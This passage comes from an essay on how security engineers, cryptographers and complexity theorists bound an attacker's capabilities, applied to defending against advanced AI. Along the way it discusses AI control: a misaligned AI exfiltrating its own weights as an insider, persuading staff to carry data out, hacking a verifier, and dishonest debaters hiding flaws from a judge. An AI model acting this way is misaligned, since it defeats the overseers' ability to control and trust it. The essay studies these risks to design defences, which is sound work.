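Neither proposal asks companies to adopt SL5 immediately. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Secure chips and buildings take years to develop, so companies would have to start on those now, but they could wait to see how capable AI becomes before accepting the daily inconvenience of SL5. This is a sensible way to prepare for a very strong attacker without adopting every measure at once.

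However, the draft is mainly about human attackers. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out as a kind of disloyal insider, and much of the security they describe would help against one. But they defer defences designed specifically for such an AI to later versions of the draft.

The right defenses also depend on what a company is protecting. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to research ideas and finds 44 ways to steal them. An employee can give away an idea in a short conversation, so limiting how fast data can leave the company hardly helps. Companies also have to follow whatever rules they adopt. Another RAND report, on security rules for industries such as nuclear power and health care, lists compliance checks and means of enforcement among the essentials.

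### Why defences accumulate

Engineers who don't limit the attacker find it hard to drop a defence once they have adopted it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, attributes this to what people can observe. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but years without one don't prove that it is secure, because a break-in may still happen. Experience can therefore show that a defence is insufficient but can't show that it is unnecessary, since that would require finding a system that lacks the defence and will never suffer a break-in.

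Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but anyone who thinks longer passwords are necessary can reply that a thief might guess it tomorrow. Comparing people who use a defence with people who don't may not settle the matter either, because both groups can have the same experience until an attack comes, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats do until a ship sinks.

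New attacks, real or imagined, therefore add defences to the list, but nothing removes them. Experts also have little to gain from calling a defence unnecessary, since people will blame them if they are wrong. The resulting list can be impossible to follow. Someone who gives each of 100 accounts its own random password of moderate strength has to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley also cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly over which advice mattered most, and says most users seem to ignore such lists.

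His remedy is to state the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. For example, evidence could refute the claim that when thieves steal one website's passwords, people who reuse passwords lose more of their other accounts. But a claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can't be refuted, because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. The same is true of "a sufficiently capable AI", which is why Bob in *Extreme Security* always has an answer. Engineers can test a monitor against a better model only if critics say what that model could do and how many attempts it would get.

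Most research on anonymous communication assumes an attacker who can watch the whole network. Gallagher, Barradas and Santos (2023) argue that without realistic limits on the attacker, designers may miss good compromises between security and usefulness.

Herley's argument shows only that nobody finds out whether the extra defences work, so some of them may still be useful. He also thinks wasted work matters less when most of it is done once, as in proving that a program is correct, than when people have to keep doing it, as with passwords. If engineers set a limit on the attacker, they can work out which defences they don't need against that attacker, but they still can't prove that no stronger one will come.

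*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that researchers improve security claims by looking for counterexamples, as scientists do with theories. The maker of a payment terminal can wait for a real attack to provide a counterexample, but AI developers can't, because the first such attack may be catastrophic. They have to look for counterexamples with weaker AI, or in tests where a failure does no harm.

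### Mossad and not Mossad

*This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014) mocks security researchers for studying exotic attacks while ordinary people still struggle with passwords. Mickens divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. He says a good password and enough sense to ignore suspicious emails will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing will save you from Mossad. The defenses he suggests against Mossad are jokes, such as "magical amulets" or faking your own death and moving into a submarine.

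The joke contains good advice for most people, who should choose a better password and stop worrying about spies. But it leaves out the three types of attacker that RAND puts between amateurs and top-priority state operations, and a defence that makes some difference against each of them is worth considering. State agencies such as Mossad also have limited budgets, so even one that could break into any company has to choose which are worth the trouble, and it may leave alone a company that is expensive to attack. An AI company whose model is worth billions can rely on this less than a person whose email is of little interest to spies.

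The AI Futures Project draws a different conclusion from the joke. If nothing works against Mossad, the sound plan is to avoid having Mossad as an enemy. For AI, this means alignment, or making sure the AI doesn't want to harm people. The group compares ordinary cybersecurity with espionage. A company can usually assume that its spam filter isn't working against it, that no attacker will spend a state's resources on it, and that the law will continue to protect it. Some CIA employees might be Russian spies, so the agency can't rely on security software in the same way and has to care about loyalty.

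This is a strong argument about superintelligence, and it matches Yudkowsky's advice to avoid ever needing security against one. But intelligence agencies also restrict what each employee knows and watch the people they have already vetted, because they can't be sure who is loyal. The draft SL5 standard likewise combines vetting with a two-person rule for some work. Developers can't yet verify that an AI is loyal, so they need both alignment and barriers while barriers can still work. The AI Futures Project largely agrees, since it considers control valuable in the early stages, when control can buy time for better solutions.

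The comparison also makes early AI seem more like Mossad than it is. Developers decide when to train a more capable model and what to connect it to, whereas a company has no say in whether Mossad exists. Alignment also doesn't protect a company from someone who steals its model and retrains it for their own use. The case for relying mainly on alignment therefore depends on two things that nobody can learn by assuming the worst: how soon AI will be able to defeat every barrier, and whether alignment will work by then.

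### Removing an assumption

Yudkowsky wants designers to avoid depending on such guesses. In his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, published by MIRI, a security expert called Coral distinguishes ordinary paranoia from a security mindset. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks each one. Someone with a security mindset, generally the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, also asks which assumptions the system's safety depends on and tries to do without them.

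Coral's example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file, encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may trick it into doing that. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash.

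Adding more hidden keys helps much less than it seems to. Suppose a program hides seven keys, and an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding each. If the chances were independent, the attacker would find all seven once in ten million attempts. But if there is a 1% chance that a bug lets the attacker read the whole disk, the chance of finding all seven is at least 1%. The extra code for hiding keys may also make such a bug more likely. Coral still wants extra defences behind the main one, provided they don't make the system too complicated to understand.

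Removing an assumption is especially valuable against an attacker who searches for rare flaws. Coral imagines a program that accepts about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. Trying random inputs, even a billion a second, would almost never find one of these, but an intelligent attacker might work out where to look.

The draft SL5 standard applies a similar idea to AI. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so that a thief who gets past every other defence still can't send them out. At one million bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to leave. The company doesn't have to guess how clever the thief is, but it does have to notice the theft within that time. The limit could also make it very difficult to train one model across several distant data centres.

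Both defences still rely on assumptions. The password hash, Yudkowsky's own example of a security mindset, replaces the shaky assumption that nobody will read the file with a better one, that the attacker can't try every possible password. It would fail against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Designers can likewise replace shaky assumptions about AI with better ones, without assuming that it is omnipotent.

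### When the excluded attacker arrives

A threat model fails when an attacker it left out turns up. In 2013, leaked documents revealed that intelligence agencies were monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes, Schneier and colleagues, 2015) then gave the internet's engineers a new threat model. Schneier had argued against worst-case thinking five years earlier, but he was willing to plan for a stronger attacker once there was evidence of one. The engineers could change the internet afterwards, but they couldn't restore the privacy of traffic the agencies had already collected.

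Limits based on human skill become outdated especially quickly when AI can supply the skill. Common Criteria already warns that people with little expertise can use attack tools that others have built and shared. The table shows how the score of the payment terminal attack could change if anyone could rent an AI that does the expert's work in a day.

| Factor | Expert | Layman with AI |
|---|---|---|
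| Time | 4 (three weeks) | 0 (one day) |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised software) | 0 (the AI writes it) |
| Total | 18 (moderate) | 4 (basic) |

The same terminal now fails at every level of the standard. The weekly key change also fails if AI shortens a two-week attack to a day. AI systems can already break into simulated company networks without human help, so evaluators can't safely treat this as a distant problem.

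RAND's levels have the same weakness because they are named after kinds of people. If AI made each hacker twenty times as productive, a gang of 50 could do the work of the 1,000 people in the SL5 standard. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-funded attackers in this way. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, but a certificate from last year doesn't show which side has gained more since.

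Engineers can reduce the problem by defining the attacker's limits by things AI can't supply as easily, such as physical access to a building or the capacity of a cable. A more intelligent AI can't make the cable carry more data, although it might persuade an employee to carry data out on a disk.

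## How cryptographers limit the attacker

Cryptographers also look for limits that a cleverer attacker can't get around. They have studied the unbounded adversary, an attacker with unlimited computing power, closely enough to know what protecting against one requires.

### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon, who described the unlimited chess program, also worked out how to keep a secret from an unlimited computer. In a paper of 1949 he defined perfect secrecy, which means that someone who intercepts the encrypted message (the ciphertext) learns nothing about the original, except perhaps its length. In symbols, for every message m and ciphertext c,

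P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m)

Suppose a spy knows that a general will send either "attack" or "defend", and thinks "attack" is 70% likely. If the general's cipher has perfect secrecy, the spy's estimate will still be 70% after intercepting the ciphertext.

A cipher called the one-time pad achieves this. The sender writes the message as a string of bits (zeros and ones), takes a key of equally many random bits, and flips each message bit wherever the key has a one. The recipient flips them back with the same key. A spy with an infinitely fast computer could try every key, but would get every possible message of that length. Since every key is equally likely, the spy couldn't tell from the ciphertext whether the message was "attack" or "defend".

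Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs this much key. Every possible message must fit the ciphertext under some key, or the spy could rule that message out. A single key can't turn one ciphertext into two messages, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. More precisely, the key must be at least as uncertain as the message, written H(K) ≥ H(M), where H measures uncertainty in bits.

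A hospital that wants to send a terabyte of compressed scans therefore needs a terabyte of secret key. It also has to get the key to the recipient safely beforehand, perhaps by a courier who could usually have carried the scans instead. The hospital can use the key only once, because anyone who combines two ciphertexts made with the same key can cancel the key out and start working on the messages. In the 1940s Soviet manufacturers duplicated some of their one-time pads, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

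Even the one-time pad isn't secure if we assume maximal AI capability. It protects a message from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but an AI with no limit on what it can know would know the key.

### What unlimited computing power rules out

Some protection against an adversary with unlimited computing power requires few resources. Two people who share a secret key can use a few hundred bits of it to detect whether anyone has altered a message. A forger could still succeed by a lucky guess, but the two people can make that chance as small as they like.

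Public-key encryption, however, is impossible against an unbounded attacker. It lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching secret key should be able to decrypt it. An unbounded attacker could run the key-making procedure with every possible random choice until it produced the published key and a secret key that works with it. Digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the owner of a secret key should be able to make, fail in much the same way, because the attacker can try every possible signature until one passes the check. Two people who have never met also can't agree on a secret over a line that the attacker can read, so customers would need a key delivered by courier before they could safely give their card number to a new online shop.

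Joint calculations become weaker but remain possible. Suppose ten hospitals want to calculate their average death rate without revealing their own figures, and every pair of hospitals has a private line. If the dishonest hospitals have unlimited computing power, the standard guarantees hold against up to three of them. They hold against four if the hospitals can also broadcast reliably to everyone at once and will accept a tiny chance of error. If the dishonest hospitals have limited computing power, they learn nothing beyond the average itself, however many of them there are, although they can stop the calculation from finishing. (Nine cheats could still work out the tenth hospital's figure from the average and their own figures, which no method of calculating it could prevent.)

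For about a century, cryptographers have had a cipher that withstands unlimited computing power, but hardly anyone uses it. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 used it, but its messages were short and both governments could afford couriers to deliver the keys.

### Polynomial time

Most modern cryptography is designed to resist attackers with limited computing power. The standard attacker is any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps, such as n³. Here n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. A cipher is secure if every such algorithm has only a negligible chance of breaking it. A chance is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every c. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible.

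Polynomials grow slowly compared with the number of possible keys. When the key length n doubles from 128 to 256 bits, n³ rises from about 2 million to about 17 million, but 2ⁿ rises from about 10³⁸ to about 10⁷⁷. If users' work grows like n³ and the attacker's grows like 2ⁿ, users can always make the attacker's work far exceed their own by lengthening the key. Under the definition, an attacker who repeats a polynomial-time attack a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success.

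However, the definition describes what happens as keys grow, so it doesn't specify how long a key to use. At n = 128, a polynomial attack that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would need 2⁷⁰⁰ steps, which nobody could carry out, while a non-polynomial attack that takes 2^(n/10) steps would need only about 7,000.

### Concrete security

To choose a key length, cryptographers use concrete security, which replaces "polynomial" and "negligible" with numbers. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) explains that a system's insecurity is usually defined as the highest chance of success that any algorithm has within stated limits. These usually cover the attacker's computing time and how often the attacker can make the system process a chosen message. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker limited to 2¹⁰⁰ operations and 2⁵⁰ blocks of messages should have at most a 2⁻²⁰ chance (about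 one in a million) of breaking a common method for authenticating messages.

One version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, has a 128-bit key, which can take 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. An attacker who made 10¹⁸ guesses a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The same attacker could try every key of DES, a 56-bit cipher from the 1970s, in less than a tenth of a second. An attacker who stopped after 2¹⁰⁰ guesses at the AES key would have about a one in 270 million chance of having found it.

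AES-256 has a 256-bit key and scrambles the data in 14 rounds, compared with 10 for AES-128. This takes about 40% more computing, which people rarely notice because most modern processors have special instructions for AES. The number of possible keys is 2¹²⁸ times as large. A quantum computer could in principle find a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, which is 2⁶⁴ for AES-128 but still 2¹²⁸ for AES-256. Anyone unsure whether such machines will arrive can therefore protect against them with little extra computing.

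AES-256 is stronger than AES-128, but not in every respect. In 2009 cryptographers found an attack on AES-256 that doesn't work on AES-128. The attack requires the victim to encrypt data under several keys related in a way the attacker chose. Well-designed software never does this, so AES-256 is still the cautious choice.

Each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it but adds very little to the work of encrypting, so cryptographers can be extra cautious with little added computation. Most defences against AI lack this advantage. A company that hires a second person to review an AI's work pays twice as much for review, and the second reviewer may miss the same things as the first.

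### Limiting resources but not ingenuity

Cryptographers limit an attacker's resources and access, but not its ingenuity. The definition of insecurity covers every algorithm within those limits, including algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. A superintelligent AI limited to 2⁸⁰ operations can only run algorithms that take 2⁸⁰ operations or fewer, so the definition already includes it. This is a good answer to Bob in *Extreme Security*, who can always imagine a cleverer AI, because he can make the attacker as clever as he likes once he has said how much computing it can do.

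Cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. They often let the attacker choose messages and see them encrypted, or even get any ciphertext decrypted except the one under attack. Real attackers can still do things these assumptions leave out, such as measuring how much power a smartcard uses or exploiting a programming mistake. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found such mistakes in how several major encryption libraries implemented sound algorithms.

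More fundamentally, nobody has proved that ciphers such as AES meet the definition. For public-key encryption, a proof that no polynomial-time attack exists would also settle the open P versus NP problem. Cryptographers instead assume that the best known attack on a well-studied cipher is close to the best possible one.

Cryptographers try to rely on as few of these assumptions as they can. Hundreds of security protocols use AES, and nobody could study them all thoroughly. Bernstein and Lange explain that cryptographers therefore prove that anyone who could break the protocol could also break AES, so specialists can concentrate on attacking AES itself. If the specialists fail for many years, people gain confidence in AES and in every protocol built on it.

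The attacker's ingenuity still matters because, although the definition covers every possible algorithm, the evidence that none of them works comes from the algorithms people have tried. An AI that is better at mathematics than those people could find an attack they missed while staying within the definition's limits.

### The discoveries of 2026

AI began to test these assumptions seriously in 2026. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. This reduced the work needed to recover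 a secret key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

Claude also improved an attack on a version of AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack became 200 to 800 times faster but remained impractical. That speedup is equivalent to shortening a key by about 8 to 10 bits. The designers of AES included more rounds than anyone knew how to attack, and the extra rounds still protect it.

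RSA, an older public-key system, relies on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the two large primes whose product is a given number. In September a programmer used Claude to adapt existing factoring software so that it ran a known method faster, and factored an 896-bit number in ten days. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work at about 30 years on a single graphics processor, so roughly 1,100 processors must have shared it.

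Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys with less work than before. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. According to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, forging one signature takes about four billion queries. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take 46 days, so a device that limited the number of queries could stop the attack. NIST had told US agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys by the end of 2013, so anyone who followed that advice was safe from these attacks more than a decade before AI found them.

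Anthropic also studied lattice cryptography, the basis for most of NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and attackers face problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. The standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure that makes keys smaller but also gives attackers something to exploit.

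Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the algorithm's running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial as the structured pieces get larger. This matters a great deal for the theory of polynomial time. The simplest formula with this kind of growth, n raised to the power log₂ n, gives only 2⁶⁴ for n = 256, the size the standards use. But the full formula has a much larger exponent, and the real attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even on the smallest versions of the standards. CIRG therefore sees no practical break, though it expects the attack to improve.

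Many security specialists thought that Anthropic had made too much of this result. They objected that useful quantum computers are still years away (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic had acknowledged that the result had no practical consequences for today's systems, but said that it lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. The distinction is reasonable because someone choosing encryption for records that must stay secret for thirty years should care about attacks that may improve.

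On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered flaws in cryptography that internet users depend on. The flaws are in the mathematics, not the software, so they have been there from the start. The companies said that there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the findings are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

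The companies haven't published their methods or named the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet judge how much security remains. But the announcement confirms that some assumptions about widely used cryptography were wrong, and had been for as long as people had relied on them. These assumptions failed without any attacker needing more computing power than expected. NIST (2026) remains confident in its new standards after assessing the lattice results, and has called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in light of what AI can do.

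These cases don't support abandoning assumed limits on the attacker. HAWK was new, and experts had attacked it for only two years. AES and RSA had survived decades of attacks, and the published discoveries about them used up only part of the margin that designers or standards bodies had built in. The undisclosed weaknesses could be worse, but the remedy would still be to replace the affected algorithms with others that rely on different assumptions, because planning for unlimited computing power would rule out public-key encryption.

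### What the new standards cost

The post-quantum standards are a good test of what people will give up for a more cautious assumption. Digital signatures show the tradeoff most clearly. The table gives the size of one signature for typical versions of each scheme.

| Scheme | What its security relies on | Signature size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 (in wide use) | Elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break | 64 |
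| RSA-2048 (in wide use) | Factoring, which a large quantum computer could break | 256 |
| HAWK-512 (withdrawn) | A newer problem about structured lattices | 555 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Better-studied problems about structured lattices | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 | The same, with a larger margin | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Only the strength of a hash function | 7,856 |

If connecting to a website involved checking five signatures, they would take up 320 bytes with P-256, about 12,000 with ML-DSA-44 and about 39,000 with SLH-DSA-128s. The extra data matters little for a video, but it could matter for a cheap sensor with a slow radio. HAWK was appealing because it would have avoided much of this extra data, but it relied on an assumption that proved false.

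Other precautions add less overhead. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. A common hybrid for key exchange adds a 32-byte elliptic-curve key to a 1,184-byte ML-KEM key, an increase of less than 3%. CIRG also calls for NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

The larger expense is finding and replacing the old cryptography. In 2024 the White House estimated that this would cost the federal government about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. If the chance of a future break were 10% and replacing the cryptography prevented the whole loss, then by the break-even rule it would be worth the money for any loss above $71 billion. Private companies will also have to pay for their own systems.

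Governments can't wait until someone breaks the old systems, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as an inequality. If x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the move to new cryptography will take, and z is how long the old cryptography will last, then x + y must not exceed z. A clinic that needs to protect records for 25 years and takes five years to change its systems needs its present encryption to last 30 years. Most signatures are less urgent, since a forger in 2040 can't use a new attack to log in to a bank in 2026. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 to change their signatures.

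The new standards may also have weaknesses, so organisations are preparing to replace them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that systems bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years, so being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. An organisation that can change its encryption quickly doesn't have to predict attackers' capabilities as far ahead.

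### When the model gives the attacker too much

Cryptographers can also make their attacker unrealistically strong by accident. Bernstein and Lange found that the standard definition of concrete security does this, because it counts the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it.

Suppose a hash function turns inputs of any length into 256-bit outputs, and its users need it to be practically impossible to find two inputs with the same output. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so such a pair must exist, and so must a short program that prints it almost instantly. Nobody knows how to write that program, but if a definition of security covers every algorithm that exists, no fixed hash function can meet it.

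Bernstein and Lange worked out a more elaborate example using P-256, an elliptic curve that many websites use. A public key is one of about 2²⁵⁶ points on the curve, and the secret key is the number of times someone must add a fixed point to itself to reach the public key. In the usual attack, the attacker takes random-looking walks from point to point. Each step depends only on the current point, so two walks that meet will stay together. When two walks with different starts meet, the attacker can usually calculate the secret key. The attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

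Now suppose the attacker has taken about 2⁸⁵ walks of 2⁸⁵ steps each from known starting points, and has stored the point where each walk ended. The walks cover about 2¹⁷⁰ points, or one in every 2⁸⁶, so a new walk of about 2⁸⁶ steps from the victim's public key has a good chance of joining an old walk and ending at a stored point, which reveals the secret key. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, the new walk would take about two and a half years, compared with 10¹³ years for the usual attack.

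But preparing the table would take about 5 × 10²⁵ years at the same speed, trillions of times longer than breaking the key without it. Bernstein and Lange found a similar attack that breaks AES-128 in about 2⁸⁵ steps, again not counting the preparation. They stress that users need not worry about these attacks.

They also found that the error varies between systems. When preparation isn't counted, the exponent in the work needed to attack elliptic curves falls by a factor of 1.5, but the exponent for RSA falls by only 1.16. Someone who trusted the definition might therefore replace elliptic curves with RSA, or use much longer keys, to stop an attack that nobody could carry out. Nichols and Zeckhauser's regulators faced the same difficulty, since exaggerating some risks more than others can lead people to deal with the wrong danger.

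Bernstein and Lange recommend measuring an attack by the area of its hardware multiplied by its running time, so that the measure includes the hardware needed to store a huge table. By this measure, the table for P-256 gives no real advantage. They also recommend counting only attacks that someone could feasibly construct. A good definition has to include everything a real attacker can do, but if it includes much more, cryptographers' failure to find an attack is no longer evidence that a system is secure.

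Preparation by an attacker can be dangerous when many people share the same numbers. In 2015 researchers spent about a week preparing an attack on a 512-bit prime that thousands of servers used to agree on keys. They could then break each connection in about a minute. *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models* models such attackers by letting them store a limited number of bits of "advice" in advance. Websites guard against a similar attack on passwords, in which thieves prepare a table of common passwords and their hashes. The website adds a different random string to each user's password before hashing it, which takes a few bytes of storage per user, so a single prepared table no longer works for everyone.

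Training an AI is also a kind of preparation, since developers may spend months on it and then run the finished model with little computing. Planners should therefore expect an AI to carry out some attacks much faster than they would predict from the computing it uses while running. But they can estimate how much computing went into its training, and no company could have carried out the 2¹⁷⁰ steps needed for the P-256 table. A planner who puts no limit on what the AI knows assumes that it has the table anyway.

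## What complexity theory says about unlimited solvers

Unlimited computing power breaks public-key encryption, but someone with far less can still check an answer. Complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory and communication it takes to solve a problem. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have worked out what a person with an ordinary computer can learn from an all-powerful machine that may give false answers. For this task, assuming an opponent with unlimited computing power gives up very little.

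### Questioning a machine that may be lying

An interactive proof is a conversation between a verifier and a prover. The verifier has limited computing power but can make random choices. The prover has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

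A well-known example is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if someone can turn one into the other just by relabelling its points. It is easy to prove that two graphs are isomorphic by showing the relabelling. It is harder to prove that they aren't, because two graphs with 100 points have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible relabellings. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier can test the claim in three steps:

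1. Flip a coin in secret to choose one of the graphs.
2. Shuffle its labels at random and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and an all-powerful prover can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the copy matches both, so the prover can only guess which one it came from. A lying prover has a one in two chance of passing each round and about a one in a million chance of passing 20. A host could use the same method to test a guest who claims to tell two wines apart.

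A faster computer doesn't help the liar, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin. But a prover that somehow knew the coin flips would pass every round. Like the one-time pad, the protocol therefore withstands unlimited computing power but not a maximal assumption. (In some versions the verifier reveals each coin flip, but the prover still mustn't be able to predict it.)

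In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, showed how far this method extends by proving that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier in this way. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these problems appear to take far too long to solve in practice, but a verifier with a laptop could check a prover's answers.

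The main technique checks enormous sums. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the total of the formula's values over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The verifier asks for a polynomial showing how the total depends on the first variable, and checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. The verifier then sets the first variable to a random number and repeats the process for the next variable.

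A prover who lied about the total has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the check. If no variable appears to a higher power than 3, a wrong polynomial can match the right one at no more than three points, so the verifier's random number almost always leaves the prover defending another false claim. After 100 rounds there is nothing left to add up, and the verifier evaluates the formula once to check the last claim. If the verifier picks from about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ numbers, a lying prover's chance of going undetected is at most 300 in 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

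A protocol that withstands the strongest dishonest prover also withstands weaker ones. However, a weaker honest prover might be unable to answer, which would make the protocol useless though not dangerous. The verifier also needs a question with an exact mathematical form, and nobody knows how to put "will this plan harm people?" in that form. The theorem covers only what the prover can achieve by answering the verifier's questions, so it offers no protection if the AI hacks the verifier's computer.

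### What limiting the prover buys

Verifiers can get much shorter proofs if they assume a cheating prover has limited computing power. Theorists call such a proof an argument. In Joe Kilian's 1992 method, the prover first writes the proof in a redundant format, in which any false proof contains so many errors that a few random checks will probably find one. The prover then hashes pieces of the proof in pairs, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one short hash is left, then sends that hash to the verifier. The verifier picks some pieces at random, and the prover reveals them along with the hashes that connect them to the final hash.

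If the proof has 2⁴⁰ pieces, about a trillion, each revealed piece comes with 40 hashes of 32 bytes. A hundred checks then require sending about 128 kilobytes, compared with at least a terabyte for the whole proof. But a prover with unlimited computing power could find different pieces with the same hash, wait to learn which pieces will be checked, and reveal whichever versions would pass.

Proofs that hold against cheaters with unlimited computing power generally can't be this short. Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad showed in 1998 that if all the messages in an interactive proof add up to c bits, someone could solve the original problem in roughly 2ᶜ steps. A problem with a very short proof of this kind must therefore be fairly easy to solve.

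Honest provers may need exponential time under Shamir's theorem. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum described interactive proofs "for muggles", the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. Their honest prover needs only polynomial time, and the verifier does little more work than reading the input. The method suits calculations that many processors can share, and it still withstands cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

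So a protocol depends on two capability assumptions, one about the cheater and one about the honest party. A protocol can give up little by assuming that the cheater is unlimited, but if it needs an unlimited honest party, it relies on work that no real machine can do.

### AI debate

Proposals for AI debate ran into this difficulty. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question while a human judge decides who won. Developers train both systems to win, hoping that people can judge arguments about questions they couldn't have answered themselves.

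The paper's example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to say how many are in each half. She might correctly say 15 for the numbers up to 50 and wrongly say 11 for the rest. Bob picks the upper half, Alice splits it again, and eventually she has to claim that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to add up small numbers and notice that 91 is 7 × 13. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob can't win. For primes up to 10¹⁸, the debate would take about 60 rounds.

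*AI safety via debate* proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right answer. Optimal play is a strong assumption. A debater challenging a count of primes, for example, has to know which half of the range contains the mistake, and for large numbers this could mean redoing the count. The paper calls the result an analogy, with no expectation that practical machine learning will solve everything in PSPACE.

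The assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power matters because, without it, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is false, and neither debater can work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with an example from the researcher Beth Barnes. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the range of possible factors in half and says that neither half contains one. Bob picks a half to challenge, and Alice divides that half in the same way. Bob can quickly test whether the number is prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. If he has to choose a half at random each time, his chance of reaching a factor is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

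Bob could tell the judge that the argument must contain a mistake, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In this example the judge could also run the quick test, but most questions people would want to ask an advanced AI have no such test.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the honest debater to polynomial time while leaving the dishonest one unlimited. The honest debater must still win with probability above one half, or every time if the procedure uses no randomness. The judge's work grows at most in proportion to the length of the question, and ideally the judge consults human opinion only a fixed number of times, no matter how long the reasoning is.

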